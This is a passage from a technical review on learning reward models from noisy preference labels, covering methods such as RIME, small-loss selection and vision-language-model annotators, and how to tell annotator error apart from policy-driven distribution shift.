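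In another experiment, Wu and Choudhury updated the reward model without collecting new labels. After each epoch of policy training, they used DIAL, their method of matching embeddings, to adapt the reward model to unlabelled answers from the current policy. The policy's true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model. DIAL addresses the policy shift but does not correct any wrong labels in the old data. Like the reweighting experiments in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this experiment does not show what happens when the flip rate also changes.

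### Adding wrong labels

Robotics researchers have tested wrong labels on a policy that is still training for longer. B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark by Kimin Lee and colleagues, provides simulated teachers that compare clips from the policy being trained, as in RLHF. Each teacher has a different weakness. One chooses between clips at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model, and another flips 10% of labels. Others skip comparisons, call ties or give more weight to the end of a clip.

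Flipping 10% of the labels badly hurt learning. But the policy was also changing in every run, so the results don't show how much the same flips would have hurt learning on a fixed set of clips. The experiments with RIME, which Cheng and colleagues designed to handle wrong labels, have the same limitation.

Automatic labellers can be wrong more often than that. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025), a model that handles both images and text compared robots' behavior, and 20–30% of its labels were wrong. Leaving out the comparisons it labelled as ties improved the results. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, also helped, but the best amount varied by task.

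In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined wrong labels with a language-model policy that moves away from the reward model's training data. They used a gold reward model to label 30,000 comparisons. In one experiment, they added 15% label noise, fitted a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model and trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against it.

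Every method tested reached a lower gold score with noisy labels than with clean ones. BSPO, the paper's own method, still did best and avoided overoptimisation. It estimates how likely each token would be in the reward model's training data and assigns a very low value to tokens that would almost never appear there. This keeps the policy near answers that the reward model can score reliably. The experiment used only one noise level, so it doesn't show how quickly the harm grows with the flip rate.

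Label noise also entered only once, when the reward model learned from a fixed dataset before the policy started to change. Nobody labelled the policy's new answers, so a wrong label could distort the policy's training but could not affect which comparisons an annotator saw next.

In another experiment, Dai and colleagues measured the damage a policy shift does when the labels are clean. They paired the policy's answers with the starting model's and checked whether the reward model agreed with the gold model. They did this separately for answers containing only tokens that were plausible given the training data and for answers with at least one implausible token.

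| Run | Only plausible tokens | At least one implausible token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 59.0% |

Accuracy fell from 74% to 60% on average, and answers with implausible tokens became more common as training went on. Smaller gaps in gold reward may explain part of the drop, but the labels contained no flips.

If the reward model instead remained 74% accurate but annotators flipped about 30% of the labels, its agreement with their labels would also fall to 60%. The agreement rate alone therefore would not show whether the answers were unfamiliar to the reward model or the labels were noisy.

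Agreement can also miss some of the harm from noise. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), annotators choose the better answer in each comparison and also say which of two comparisons has the stronger preference. The researchers flipped 10%, 30% or 50% of these extra labels while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a version of DPO. As noise increased, the reward gaps between answers became less accurate estimates of preference strength, but the model's accuracy at choosing the better answer changed only slightly, and it rose for one variant. This is a special case because the ordinary labels were left unchanged.

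### Fixed or fresh comparisons?

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, explain why a fixed dataset may not be enough. They prove that a cautious learner's shortfall is at most of order √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C measures how poorly they cover the best policy's answers. For language models, C could be very large. The researchers measured an average KL divergence of 456 even between two chat models from the Gemma family. They therefore propose collecting labels in large batches and updating the policy before each batch.

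Their method learns the probability P that annotators prefer one answer to another, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model, and looks for a policy that no other policy can beat, subject to a KL penalty. A constant flip rate e changes P to e + (1 − 2e) × P. This has the same effect on the target policy as making the KL penalty 1/(1 − 2e) times as strong, or 1.67 times at a flip rate of 0.2. A developer who knows the flip rate can cancel this effect exactly by weakening the penalty, although estimating P accurately still takes more labels. Exact cancellation isn't possible when flips shrink reward gaps unevenly.

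Training on newly generated answers doesn't always work better than training on a fixed set, even with clean labels. Dai and colleagues compared DPO on a fixed set of comparisons with methods that generate new answers and score them with a reward model. The DPO policy won 62% of the time against one trained with ordinary PPO, but only 26% against one trained with BSPO. New answers helped only when the training method kept the policy from exploiting the reward model. None of these policies received new labels, so the experiment doesn't compare old labels with new ones.

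Research on noisy preference labels often uses fixed datasets. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that the symmetric losses described earlier can yield correctly ordered rewards even when labels are noisy, and that the correct order is enough to improve a policy. Improvement is a modest aim, though, because the order doesn't determine how large the differences between rewards are. Their algorithm, SymPO, is an offline method.

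*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) repeatedly uses unreliable comparisons to revise a model's training data. The method starts with a dataset of example answers, some of them poor. In each round, the model proposes alternatives, and annotators compare them with the existing answers to decide which to replace. The method then trains the model from scratch on the revised dataset.

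They compared this with DPO. When comparisons are unreliable, DPO overoptimises if the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak, and can't improve much if the penalty is strong. Refining the dataset gave better results than DPO, both with language models as annotators and with people working under time limits. Retraining from scratch may be part of the reason, as it allows large changes without building on an overoptimised policy. That fits the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, where restarts also worked.

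The time limits make this one of the more realistic tests, since hurried people probably make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. But the two methods also differ in their training data and in how they train on it, so the result can't be attributed to fresh comparisons alone.

### An experiment that would separate noise from policy shift

Researchers could separate the effects of drift and label noise by extending Wolf and colleagues' four-round experiment. The extended experiment would need three sources of comparisons, each tested at flip rates of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 with the same number of labels.

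| Source of the comparisons | What the runs would measure |
|---|---|
| The starting policy in every round | Noise without new kinds of comparison |
| A recording of the comparisons from a run without flips | Noise with a policy shift that the flips cannot influence |
| The current policy, trained on the flipped labels | Noise in the full loop |

If flipping labels lowered the final gold score by the same amount with the starting policy's comparisons as with the recorded ones, the harms from label noise and policy shift would be additive. A larger drop with the recorded comparisons would mean that wrong labels do more damage when the comparisons keep changing.

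The difference between the recorded comparisons and the full loop would show what happens when wrong labels influence later comparisons. A flipped label might steer the policy towards bad answers, but the annotator would then see those answers and could correct the error with later labels.

The simulated annotator should sample its labels from the Bradley-Terry model before any are flipped, so that they are less reliable when the two answers are closer in quality. The researchers should also test each reward model on clean labels for both old and new answers.

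The experiment would take a moderate amount of compute. Wolf and colleagues needed about 35 hours on one A100 GPU for each four-round run, plus about 18 hours to score the results with the gold model. At that rate, nine conditions with eight seeds each would take about 3,800 hours, or 20 days on eight GPUs.

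## Can a loss threshold tell a wrong label from an unfamiliar comparison?

A loss threshold treats any label that strongly contradicts the reward model as the annotator's mistake, even though the model may be wrong. This works on comparisons where the model is more accurate than annotators, but a policy shift can produce comparisons where it is much less accurate. A wrong label and a correct label on an unfamiliar comparison can have the same loss, so a threshold on the loss alone cannot separate them.

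### Small-loss selection

Small-loss selection trains a model only on examples whose recorded labels already have high probability under the model. The idea comes from image classification, where neural networks tend to learn general patterns first and memorise wrong labels later, so wrong labels tend to have the highest losses early in training. In *Co-teaching* (2018), two networks train side by side, and each selects the lowest-loss examples in a batch for the other to train on. This requires a fairly reliable classifier, which the method relies on early training to produce.

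Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, worked out how accurate a model must be for its losses to separate wrong labels from correct ones. When every comparison has one correct label and a constant flip rate e, a perfect fit to the noisy labels gives the correct label a probability of 1 − e. They prove that flipped labels have higher losses than correct ones if the model's probabilities are all within 1/2 − e of that perfect fit. At e = 0.2, the perfect fit gives the correct label 80%, and the model's probability must be within 30 percentage points of that. This keeps it above 50%, so the condition requires the model to already rank every comparison correctly. Gui and colleagues expect the condition to hold for only some examples in practice, which is enough for selecting a small, clean part of the data.

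A high loss may also mean that an example is hard. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) points out that networks ignore some correctly labelled examples early in training for this reason. *Searching to Exploit Memorization Effect in Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) describes an automated search for the best number of high-loss examples to drop at each stage of training. The schedules it found dropped more examples than had wrong labels. Losing some correct labels may be worth it for a large, fixed set of images, but in online RLHF, the correct labels with high losses are often the ones the reward model most needs to learn from.

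### How RIME filters labels

RIME, the robotics method by Cheng and colleagues, adapts small-loss selection to a policy that is still training. They measure the mismatch between a label and the model's prediction by the KL divergence between them. When the label names a winner, this equals the cross-entropy loss, −ln of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. After each labelling session, RIME does the following:

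1. It computes the loss of every label collected so far under the current reward model.
2. It keeps the labels whose loss is below a lower threshold.
3. It reverses the labels whose loss is above 3 ln 10, or about 6.9. These are labels to which the model gave a probability below 0.1%.
4. It trains the reward model on the kept and reversed labels and leaves out those in between.

RIME stores the labels it leaves out, so it can use a label in a later session if the model's prediction comes to match that label.

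The lower threshold is

−ln r + r/2 + β × s

where r is the largest loss among the labels used in the last update, s is the standard deviation of the losses, and β is a weight that falls from 3 to 1 during training. The first two terms come from a theorem about flipped labels. The last term is an allowance for policy shift. RIME sets r to infinity at the start, which makes the threshold infinite too, so the first update uses every label.

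RIME's other component is the warm start. RIME builds on PEBBLE, in which the robot explores before anyone labels anything and is rewarded for reaching states far from those it has already visited. RIME also trains the reward model to predict this exploration reward, so that the model and the policy are consistent when labelling begins. Cheng and colleagues introduced the warm start because early selection errors tend to accumulate. However, a reward model trained only to predict this reward has not yet learned what the annotators want.

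### What the theorem proves

Suppose that no correct label has a loss above r. The model then gives every correct label a probability of at least exp(−r). The opposite label gets whatever probability is left, which is at most 1 − exp(−r). A flipped label is the opposite of a correct one, so

loss of a flipped label ≥ −ln(1 − exp(−r))

For small r, this is close to −ln r + r/2, the expression in RIME's threshold.

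| Largest loss of a correct label (r) | Lowest probability of a correct label | Smallest possible loss of a flipped label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 2.35 |
| 0.30 | 74% | 1.35 |
| 0.50 | 61% | 0.93 |
| 0.69 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 37% | 0.46 |
| 3.00 | 5% | 0.05 |

At r = 0.1, correct labels have losses of at most 0.1 and flipped labels have losses of at least 2.35, so any threshold between those values separates them. The ranges meet at r = ln 2, or about 0.69, where the model gives some correct label only a 50% chance. Above that value, they can overlap. The proof therefore guarantees separation only if the model already ranks every comparison correctly, and such a model would have little left to learn about which output is better. Gui and colleagues' theorem leads to the same condition.

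The premise must also hold for the flipped comparisons, because the proof uses the loss their labels would have had without the flip. Nobody can observe that loss, so RIME substitutes the largest loss among the labels it trained on last time, which came from earlier policies and had already passed the filter.

After a policy shift, a correct label can easily have a high loss. If the model misjudges a new kind of comparison and gives the correct label a probability of 5%, that label has a loss of 3.0. A flipped label on a familiar comparison has the same loss when the model correctly gives the other answer a probability of 95%. If the model gives the correct label a probability below 0.1%, RIME reverses the label and trains on the wrong answer.

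Small errors in the learned reward can produce such extreme confidence. The model scores each time step between −1 and 1 and adds up the scores over a clip of 50 steps. It gives a label a probability below 0.1% when the rejected clip's total is more than 6.9 higher than the preferred clip's, or about 0.14 per step. The model could well make errors of that size when a robot finds a new way of walking.

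The premise also fails if annotators waver between outputs. At a true reward gap of 2, even a perfect reward model assigns a 12% probability to a vote for the worse output. Such a vote is not a flipped label, but its loss is 2.13, and allowing for it lowers the guaranteed minimum loss for flipped labels to 0.13. Cheng and colleagues' main tests avoid this problem because their simulated teacher never wavers.

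### When is a surprising label probably wrong?

A simple calculation shows when filtering is a good bet. Suppose annotators flip a share e of the labels and never waver, the model ranks a share a of some kind of comparison correctly, and the two kinds of error are independent. A label contradicts the model when the model is right and the label is flipped, which has probability a × e, or when the model is wrong and the label is correct, which has probability (1 − a) × (1 − e). Mistakes outnumber correct labels among the contradicting ones only if

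a > 1 − e

The model must therefore be right more often than the annotators. The table shows the effect of a filter that discards every label that contradicts the model, at a flip rate of 0.2.

| Model's accuracy on these comparisons | Mistakes among discarded labels | Mistakes among kept labels |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 83% | 1% |
| 80% | 50% | 6% |
| 60% | 27% | 14% |

A model can become more accurate than its annotators on familiar comparisons because random mistakes average out over many labels, but it hasn't trained on many labels for unfamiliar ones. Dai and colleagues' reward model was only about 60% accurate on answers with implausible tokens. At that accuracy, the filter would discard more correct labels than wrong ones unless more than 40% of the labels were wrong.

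The last column of the table can make a harmful filter look useful. Even when the model ranks only 60% of comparisons correctly, the share of mistakes among the kept labels falls from 20% to 14%. But when the model ranks a comparison wrongly, the filter discards every correct label for it, because those labels contradict the model, and keeps every flipped one. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the filter treats them the same way.

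Most filters discard only labels to which the model assigns very low probability. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, a high threshold mostly removes mistakes. But the losses alone are not enough to determine whether this calibration carries over to comparisons from a new policy.

### An allowance that shrinks on a schedule

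Cheng and colleagues added the term β × s because they expected unfamiliar comparisons to make the losses fluctuate, but wrong labels also make them fluctuate. Suppose the model is 95% sure about every comparison. Labels that agree with it then have a loss of 0.05, and labels that contradict it have a loss of 3.0. If 10% of labels contradict the model, the standard deviation of the losses is 0.88. If 30% do, it is 1.35. The figures are the same whether the contradicting labels come from careless annotators or from comparisons that the model misjudges. So when annotators get more careless, the allowance grows and more of their wrong labels pass the threshold.

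The first two terms of the threshold can fall when the threshold should rise. After a policy shift, correct labels for less familiar comparisons tend to have higher losses, which raises r. If r goes from 0.1 to 0.5, the sum of those terms falls from 2.35 to 0.94, so the allowance has to grow by about 1.4 just to keep the threshold the same.

The weight β depends only on how long training has lasted. On Walker, where a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk, it falls from 3 to 1 over about the first 60 of 150–200 passes of reward-model training. For the same spread of losses, a policy that changes late gets a third of the allowance it would have got at the start. The schedule suits a policy that changes most early in training, but language-model developers who collect new comparisons every week can't assume theirs will.

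By the end of training, the threshold had settled at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on Button-press, where a robotic arm presses a button. RIME was then leaving out labels to which the model gave a probability below 38% on Walker and 49% on Button-press. On Button-press, this is nearly every label that contradicts the model. With annotators who waver, such thresholds would also remove honest votes. On Walker, even with a perfect reward model, the threshold would remove every vote for the worse output once the reward gap exceeded 0.5. Training on only the votes for the better output would then keep pushing the two scores apart.

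### Tests with random mistakes

RIME nevertheless did well in Cheng and colleagues' own experiments. They flipped between 10% and 30% of labels on six simulated robot tasks and compared RIME with PEBBLE, which has no filter. Averaged over the noise levels, RIME did much better on five tasks. On the sixth, Cheetah, the two were level, with returns (total true reward per episode) of 602 and 605.

They also removed RIME's components one at a time. These are the results with 30% of labels flipped, averaged over five runs:

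| Version | Return on Walker | Success on Button-press |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, without RIME's components | 431 | 22% |
| Warm start only | 483 | 26% |
| Both thresholds, no warm start | 457 | 65% |
| Warm start and reversal | 492 | 35% |
| Warm start and lower threshold | 693 | 51% |
| Full method | 741 | 80% |

On Walker, the warm start added 52 points without the thresholds and 284 with them, which fits the theory that a filter needs a good model to begin with. At 10% noise, using the thresholds without the warm start lowered the return from 749 to 688, although the results varied a lot between runs. Reversing labels helped in every case here. RIME reverses a label only when the model gives it a probability below 0.1%.

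Cheng and colleagues then replaced the changing lower threshold with a fixed one. On Walker at 30% noise, thresholds of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 gave returns of 98, 179, 256, 468 and 325. The best was far below RIME's 741 and slightly below the 492 that RIME reached with no lower threshold. Four of the five did worse than PEBBLE. A low threshold is especially harmful early in training, because a model that has learned nothing gives each label a probability of about 50%, for a loss of 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would remove nearly every label.

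This shows that the filter should start out lenient, but not that it has to respond to policy shift. Another method tested, adaptive denoising training, drops a growing share of the labels with the highest losses, up to a set maximum. With no warm start for either method, it reached 572 on Walker and 74% on Button-press, compared with 457 and 65% for RIME's thresholds. Its maximum share was 30%, the same as the flip rate, which a real developer wouldn't know. Even so, a preset schedule may provide much of the benefit of RIME's thresholds.

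Cheng and colleagues also tried a more direct measure of unfamiliarity, the disagreement among RIME's three reward models, whose predictions tend to differ on comparisons unlike those in the training data. On Walker at 30% noise, setting the allowance for each comparison by this disagreement did worse than using the spread of losses. Disagreement jumped whenever new labels arrived, which often made the filter accept too many of them. Accepting new labels is right when the comparisons are unfamiliar, but 30% of these labels were flipped, and disagreement may well have detected the new comparisons correctly without helping to identify which labels were wrong.

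With a perfect teacher, every label that RIME's filter removes or reverses is correct, so filtering can only lose information. RIME still scored 959 on Walker, compared with 877 for PEBBLE, and 678 on Quadruped, a four-legged robot, compared with 620. Losing correct labels evidently did little harm in these tasks, unless the warm start made up for it. The policy changed throughout training, so the filter can tolerate at least some policy shift.

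RIME fails when enough labels are flipped. On Walker with 1,000 labels, its return fell from 647 at 35% noise to 498 at 40% and 164 at 45%. On Cheetah, it fell from 404 at 35% to 247 at 40%. Cheng and colleagues consider RIME to have failed at 45% noise on Walker and 40% on Cheetah, even with ten times as many labels.

The loss of information from random flips doesn't fully explain these results. By the usual factor of (1 − 2e)², where e is the noise rate, 10,000 labels at 40% noise carry as much information as 400 clean ones, while 1,000 labels at 30% carry as much as 160. But on Walker, the larger dataset gave a return of 555, compared with 741 for the smaller one. Self-reinforcing selection errors would produce this pattern, though other parts of the training method may also work poorly with noisy labels.

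Real people were easier to learn from than those simulations suggest. Five students without a background in robotics each compared clips of a one-legged robot learning to backflip. They labelled clips from RIME and PEBBLE in shuffled order, without knowing which method had produced which clip. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with an expert-designed reward function. RIME still learned consecutive backflips from 100 labels and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. Some of the disagreements were probably close calls, or reflected a different idea of a good backflip, and would do less damage than randomly flipped labels.

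### Mistakes that depend on the comparison

Random flips are the easiest case for a loss threshold, because most of them fall on comparisons where the model predicts the answer with high confidence. People are more likely to make mistakes when two clips look alike or when a small detail decides which is better. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME on mistakes of this kind in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Using the same kind of simulated teacher as Cheng and colleagues, they flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels, either at random or according to a rule, and averaged the results over five runs.

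One rule flipped the labels on comparisons where the current model predicted the smallest reward gaps. As the model learned, the mistakes moved to the comparisons where its predictions were then least certain. Another rule flipped labels on similar clips, and a third used differences in the force at the robot's joints. A fourth, designed to evade RIME, chose the comparisons where the wrong label would have the lowest loss. The table gives RIME's return with 30% of labels flipped.

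| Where the mistakes fall | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Where the reward model is least sure | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| On similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| On clips with different joint forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Where the wrong label has the lowest loss | 550 | 408 | 85 |

On HalfCheetah, wrong labels on comparisons the model is unsure about cut the return from 473 to 182. At 40% noise, they cut it from 309 to 2. A loss threshold can hardly detect them. Suppose the model predicts a gap of 0.2. A label that agrees with the prediction has a loss of 0.60, and one that contradicts it has a loss of 0.80, so both fall below RIME's final threshold of 0.97 on Walker. The rule that adds this noise also flips every label in the uncertain group, so the model gets only wrong labels for comparisons it is still learning to judge.

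The rule designed to evade RIME tends to pick comparisons that the model already ranks wrongly, so flipping the labels makes them agree with the model's mistakes. A strict filter does similar damage by itself when it discards correct labels for comparisons that the model misjudges.

The results on Walker are harder to explain. Every pattern in the table did less harm there than random flips, and the return was 498 with mistakes where the model was unsure, compared with 363 with random flips. Li and colleagues suggest that how well a filter works depends on the task. The return with random flips is also suspiciously low. Cheng and colleagues reported 741 for RIME on Walker with 30% random flips and the same number of labels. Compared with 741, all four patterns would look more harmful than random flips. It isn't clear why the two results differ so much.

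Across eight patterns of mistakes on the three tasks, the return was lower than with random flips in 83% of cases at 10% noise, 46% at 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The patterns that combined mistakes on uncertain comparisons with another rule were often the most harmful. On HalfCheetah at 40% noise, the return was 270 with mistakes on similar clips, but almost zero when these were combined with mistakes on uncertain comparisons.

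Li and colleagues also compared RIME with PEBBLE and two other methods that don't filter labels. RIME was the best of the four in 6% of cases on HalfCheetah, 37% on Walker and 44% on Quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, each would be the best 25% of the time, so RIME did somewhat better than chance on Walker and Quadruped. Its low rate on HalfCheetah fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that RIME had no advantage over PEBBLE on their version of that task.

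In a further test on Walker, the learner was given the number of wrong labels and the fact that they fell on similar clips. Leaving out that number of pairs, starting with the most similar, consistently beat RIME. At 30% and 40% noise, even leaving out half of all pairs helped. The labels therefore contained enough information for better learning, but RIME's loss threshold led it to discard labels it should have kept. *CleanRM* (2026) similarly criticizes older denoising methods for reward models, most of which assume the same noise rate for every example.

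### Vision-language models as annotators

The mistakes vision-language models make as automatic labellers provide a more natural test than errors generated by researchers' rules. Li and colleagues asked three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL to compare images from CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, and Soccer, where a robotic arm has to push a ball into a goal. They also trained policies on labels with the same share flipped at random. Higher returns are better, and the two larger models had only one run each.

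| Task and size of the labelling model | Wrong labels | Return with its labels | Return with random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7 billion parameters | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model was wrong on nearly half of the CartPole comparisons, but the policy still learned to balance the pole fairly well. Most of the mistakes were on pairs of images in which the pole leaned at almost the same angle, so they lost little reward. Randomly flipping labels at the same rate ruined training. But when 7% of the labels were wrong, the model's mistakes did more harm than random flips.

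Soccer was too hard for all three models, and none of the policies solved it. In one comparison, the ball was already in the goal, but the labelling model described it as out of view. If the labelling model misses the ball whenever the goal hides it, the reward model will learn the same mistake, and the resulting labels will have low losses.

Two other systems keep RIME's thresholds but don't discard the labels in between. *Preference VLM* (2025) sends a sample of them to a human, and *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) sends them to a more reliable labeller. This could recover correct labels on unfamiliar comparisons. But both systems still automatically reverse labels whose loss is above the upper threshold, so neither checks the cases where the reward model is most confidently wrong.

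### How many correct labels does a filter discard?

The experiments with RIME report returns or success rates, which show whether a policy learned but not how many correct labels the filter threw away. The researchers could have counted those labels because they created the wrong ones themselves by flipping them.

*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models in a cycle, each on the labels with the smallest losses under another model. At 40% noise, the method kept 60% of the labels in each batch, and about 80% of the labels it trained on were correct.

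At 40% noise, 60 of every 100 labels are correct. The method keeps 60 labels, about 48 of them correct, so it discards about 12 correct labels and 28 wrong ones. That is about a fifth of the correct labels and 70% of the wrong ones. At 20% noise, 80 of every 100 labels are correct. If the method still keeps only 60, it must discard at least a quarter of the correct labels, even if it removes all 20 wrong ones.

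The policies also did better. On Button-press at 40% noise, PEBBLE failed completely, while the cycle of three models reached a success rate of about 40%. Adding one expert demonstration raised it to about 90%. On a drawer-opening task, the vision-language model Gemini-1.5-Flash got 36.4% of labels wrong, but the full method still succeeded about 90% of the time. The method worked better when the models selected labels for one another than when each selected its own, probably because they made somewhat different errors. But all three learn from comparisons of the same policies, so a new kind of behavior is unfamiliar to all of them.

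Huang and colleagues do not report which comparisons the 12 discarded correct labels came from. If they were spread evenly over all comparisons, discarding them would be much like using a slightly smaller dataset. If most came from the newest policy's comparisons, the filter would be removing the labels that the reward model most needed. To find out, researchers would have to count discarded correct labels separately for old and new comparisons.

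For language models, *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) defines two measures for a filter that keeps only comparisons on which the model is confident. Coverage is the share of comparisons that remain. Clean accuracy is the share of these on which the model's own prediction matches the label before any flip. Reporting both shows whether a filter gains accuracy by discarding most of the data. However, neither measures the harm from discarding the comparisons that the model is unsure about.

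Real preference data rarely come with correct labels to check against, so Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, judged 13 cleaning methods by the quality of the language models trained on the cleaned data. One method, which resembles a loss threshold, trains eight reward models on the dataset, averages their scores and picks out the labels that contradict those averages most strongly. Yeh and Li treated 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels as wrong and reported the best result for each dataset. A gold reward model scored the answers of the resulting Llama3-8B policies.

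| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspicious labels removed | Suspicious labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 6.33 | 5.25 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.11 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 6.13 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 5.21 |

Removing the suspicious labels helped a little on three datasets and hurt on one, even with the best choice of percentage. Reversing them lowered the score on three and made almost no difference on UltraFeedback. Many of these labels were probably correct, which would explain both results. Removing a correct label loses information, while reversing it adds a mistake that matches the reward model's error. RIME's reversals may have worked better because its cut-off was much stricter and because, in its simulation, a label favoring the worse clip was always a mistake. The four datasets above were fixed, so policy shift could not make the reward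 models less reliable while they were selecting labels.

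## What extra information separates distribution shift from annotator error?

Labels alone cannot separate distribution shift from annotator error, because different combinations of reward gap and flip rate can give every label the same probability. In the running example, a reward gap of 0.5 and a flip rate of 20% put about 43% of the late labels on the worse output. A gap of 2 and a flip rate of about 40% would do the same. Collecting more labels on the same comparison doesn't help, because any set of them is equally likely under both explanations.

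Comparisons that share outputs add some information, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, but this information almost vanishes when the gaps are small. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) gives the general result that, without a further assumption, noisy labels don't determine a flip rate that can vary from example to example.

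A common assumption is that the data contain anchor points, examples whose correct label is almost certain. In preference data, an anchor point could be a comparison between a correct sum and a wrong one. At a gap of 4, about 21% of labels favor the worse output if the flip rate is 0.2, and about 41% if it is 0.404. But anchor points measure the error rate only on obvious comparisons, and annotators may well make more mistakes on hard ones.

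### What each measurement should show

The table gives the expected result of five measurements when only one cause is present. The entries are inferred from the two-stage model of labelling, not from experiments.

| Measurement | Reward model misjudges new comparisons | New comparisons are closer | Flip rate rises | Preferences drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several annotators label one new comparison | Most contradict the model | Split vote | Split vote | Most contradict the model |
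| The same annotator labels it twice | No change | More reversals if the annotator wavers | More reversals | No change over a short interval |
| Annotators relabel a frozen set of old comparisons | No change | No change | Votes move towards an even split | Some majorities reverse |
| Policy probability ratios | Large change | Large change | No change | No change |
| Two trusted people label each new comparison | They agree with the annotators | They often disagree with each other | They agree with each other more than with the annotators | Depends on whose preferences they share |

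No single row separates all four causes. In practice, several will probably be present at once, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### Asking about the same comparison again

Suppose the reward model gives output A a 95% chance of winning, and an annotator picks B. A loss threshold cannot show whether the label or the model is wrong, but labels from five more annotators usually would. At a flip rate of 0.2, each new label favors A with probability 77% if the model is right. If the true preference is just as strong in the other direction, the probability is 23%. The majority of five labels points to the wrong explanation about 8% of the time.

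Extra annotators don't help explain the 43% in the running example, because their votes would split 57 to 43 under either explanation. *InstanT* (2023), a paper on learning from partly labelled data, seems to contradict this by proving that three informative noisy labels per example are necessary and sufficient to identify the example's flip rates.

The theorem applies to examples with one hidden correct label that every annotator is trying to report. If annotators shared a fixed preference on each comparison, three labels would all agree 52% of the time at a flip rate of 0.2 and 28% of the time at 0.404. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each annotator instead forms a separate preference, and three labels all agree 27% of the time in both versions of the running example.

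Asking the same person twice can separate mistakes from lasting differences between people, but not from changes in one person's preference. An annotator with a fixed preference gives the same label twice 68% of the time at a flip rate of 0.2, and 52% at 0.404. If the annotator decides afresh each time, the figure is 51% at either flip rate.

The direction of the changes also helps separate drift from random error. Random slips should move about as many labels into a category as out of it, whereas drift should move more labels one way than the other. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes two annotators who judged whether examples of antithesis in research papers were annoying. Each unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. The first gave the same label both times for 61 items, and the second for 67. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and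 four away from it.

The second annotator changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it. Their share of "annoying" labels on recent papers had risen from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in the next, but two changes are far too few to establish drift. Eighty repeats can roughly measure reliability but can still be too few to detect a near doubling in how often someone uses a label.

### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

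*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether annotators hold stable preferences before training on their answers. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor harmfulness ratings of 100 and 0, although the requests differed mainly in wording.

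They also tested the effect of excluding inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. They report in the abstract that this changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifts the average rating by over 13 points. Both numbers need careful interpretation.

The 13 points are the difference between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half. If the halves gave equally many ratings, removing one would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The verdicts came from majority votes among five annotators, who were drawn repeatedly. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the other half changed it on 11. If the 18.6% adds these two counts, it would fit a set of about 150 prompts, and keeping only the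 more consistent annotators changed the verdict on about 11% of them. Some verdicts would probably also change with a random half, particularly when the vote is close.

Ghafouri and colleagues measure inconsistency without repeated items. They divide the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected for a random selection of that person's ratings, so an annotator who carefully separates mild from severe prompts on one theme can look inconsistent. The less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings on average, so removing them would make the training data stricter and possibly cleaner. The researchers leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

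Even a good consistency test misses mistakes that an annotator always makes. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may give the same answer every time without judging what the developer asked about.

### A frozen set of old comparisons

Relabelling old comparisons shows whether the annotators have changed, because a new policy can't alter the outputs being compared. In the running example, if only the policy has changed, 27% of the new labels on early comparisons with a gap of 2 should still favor the worse output. If the flip rate has risen to 0.404, 43% of them will. With about 150 labels in each of two rounds, a test at the 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting this change.

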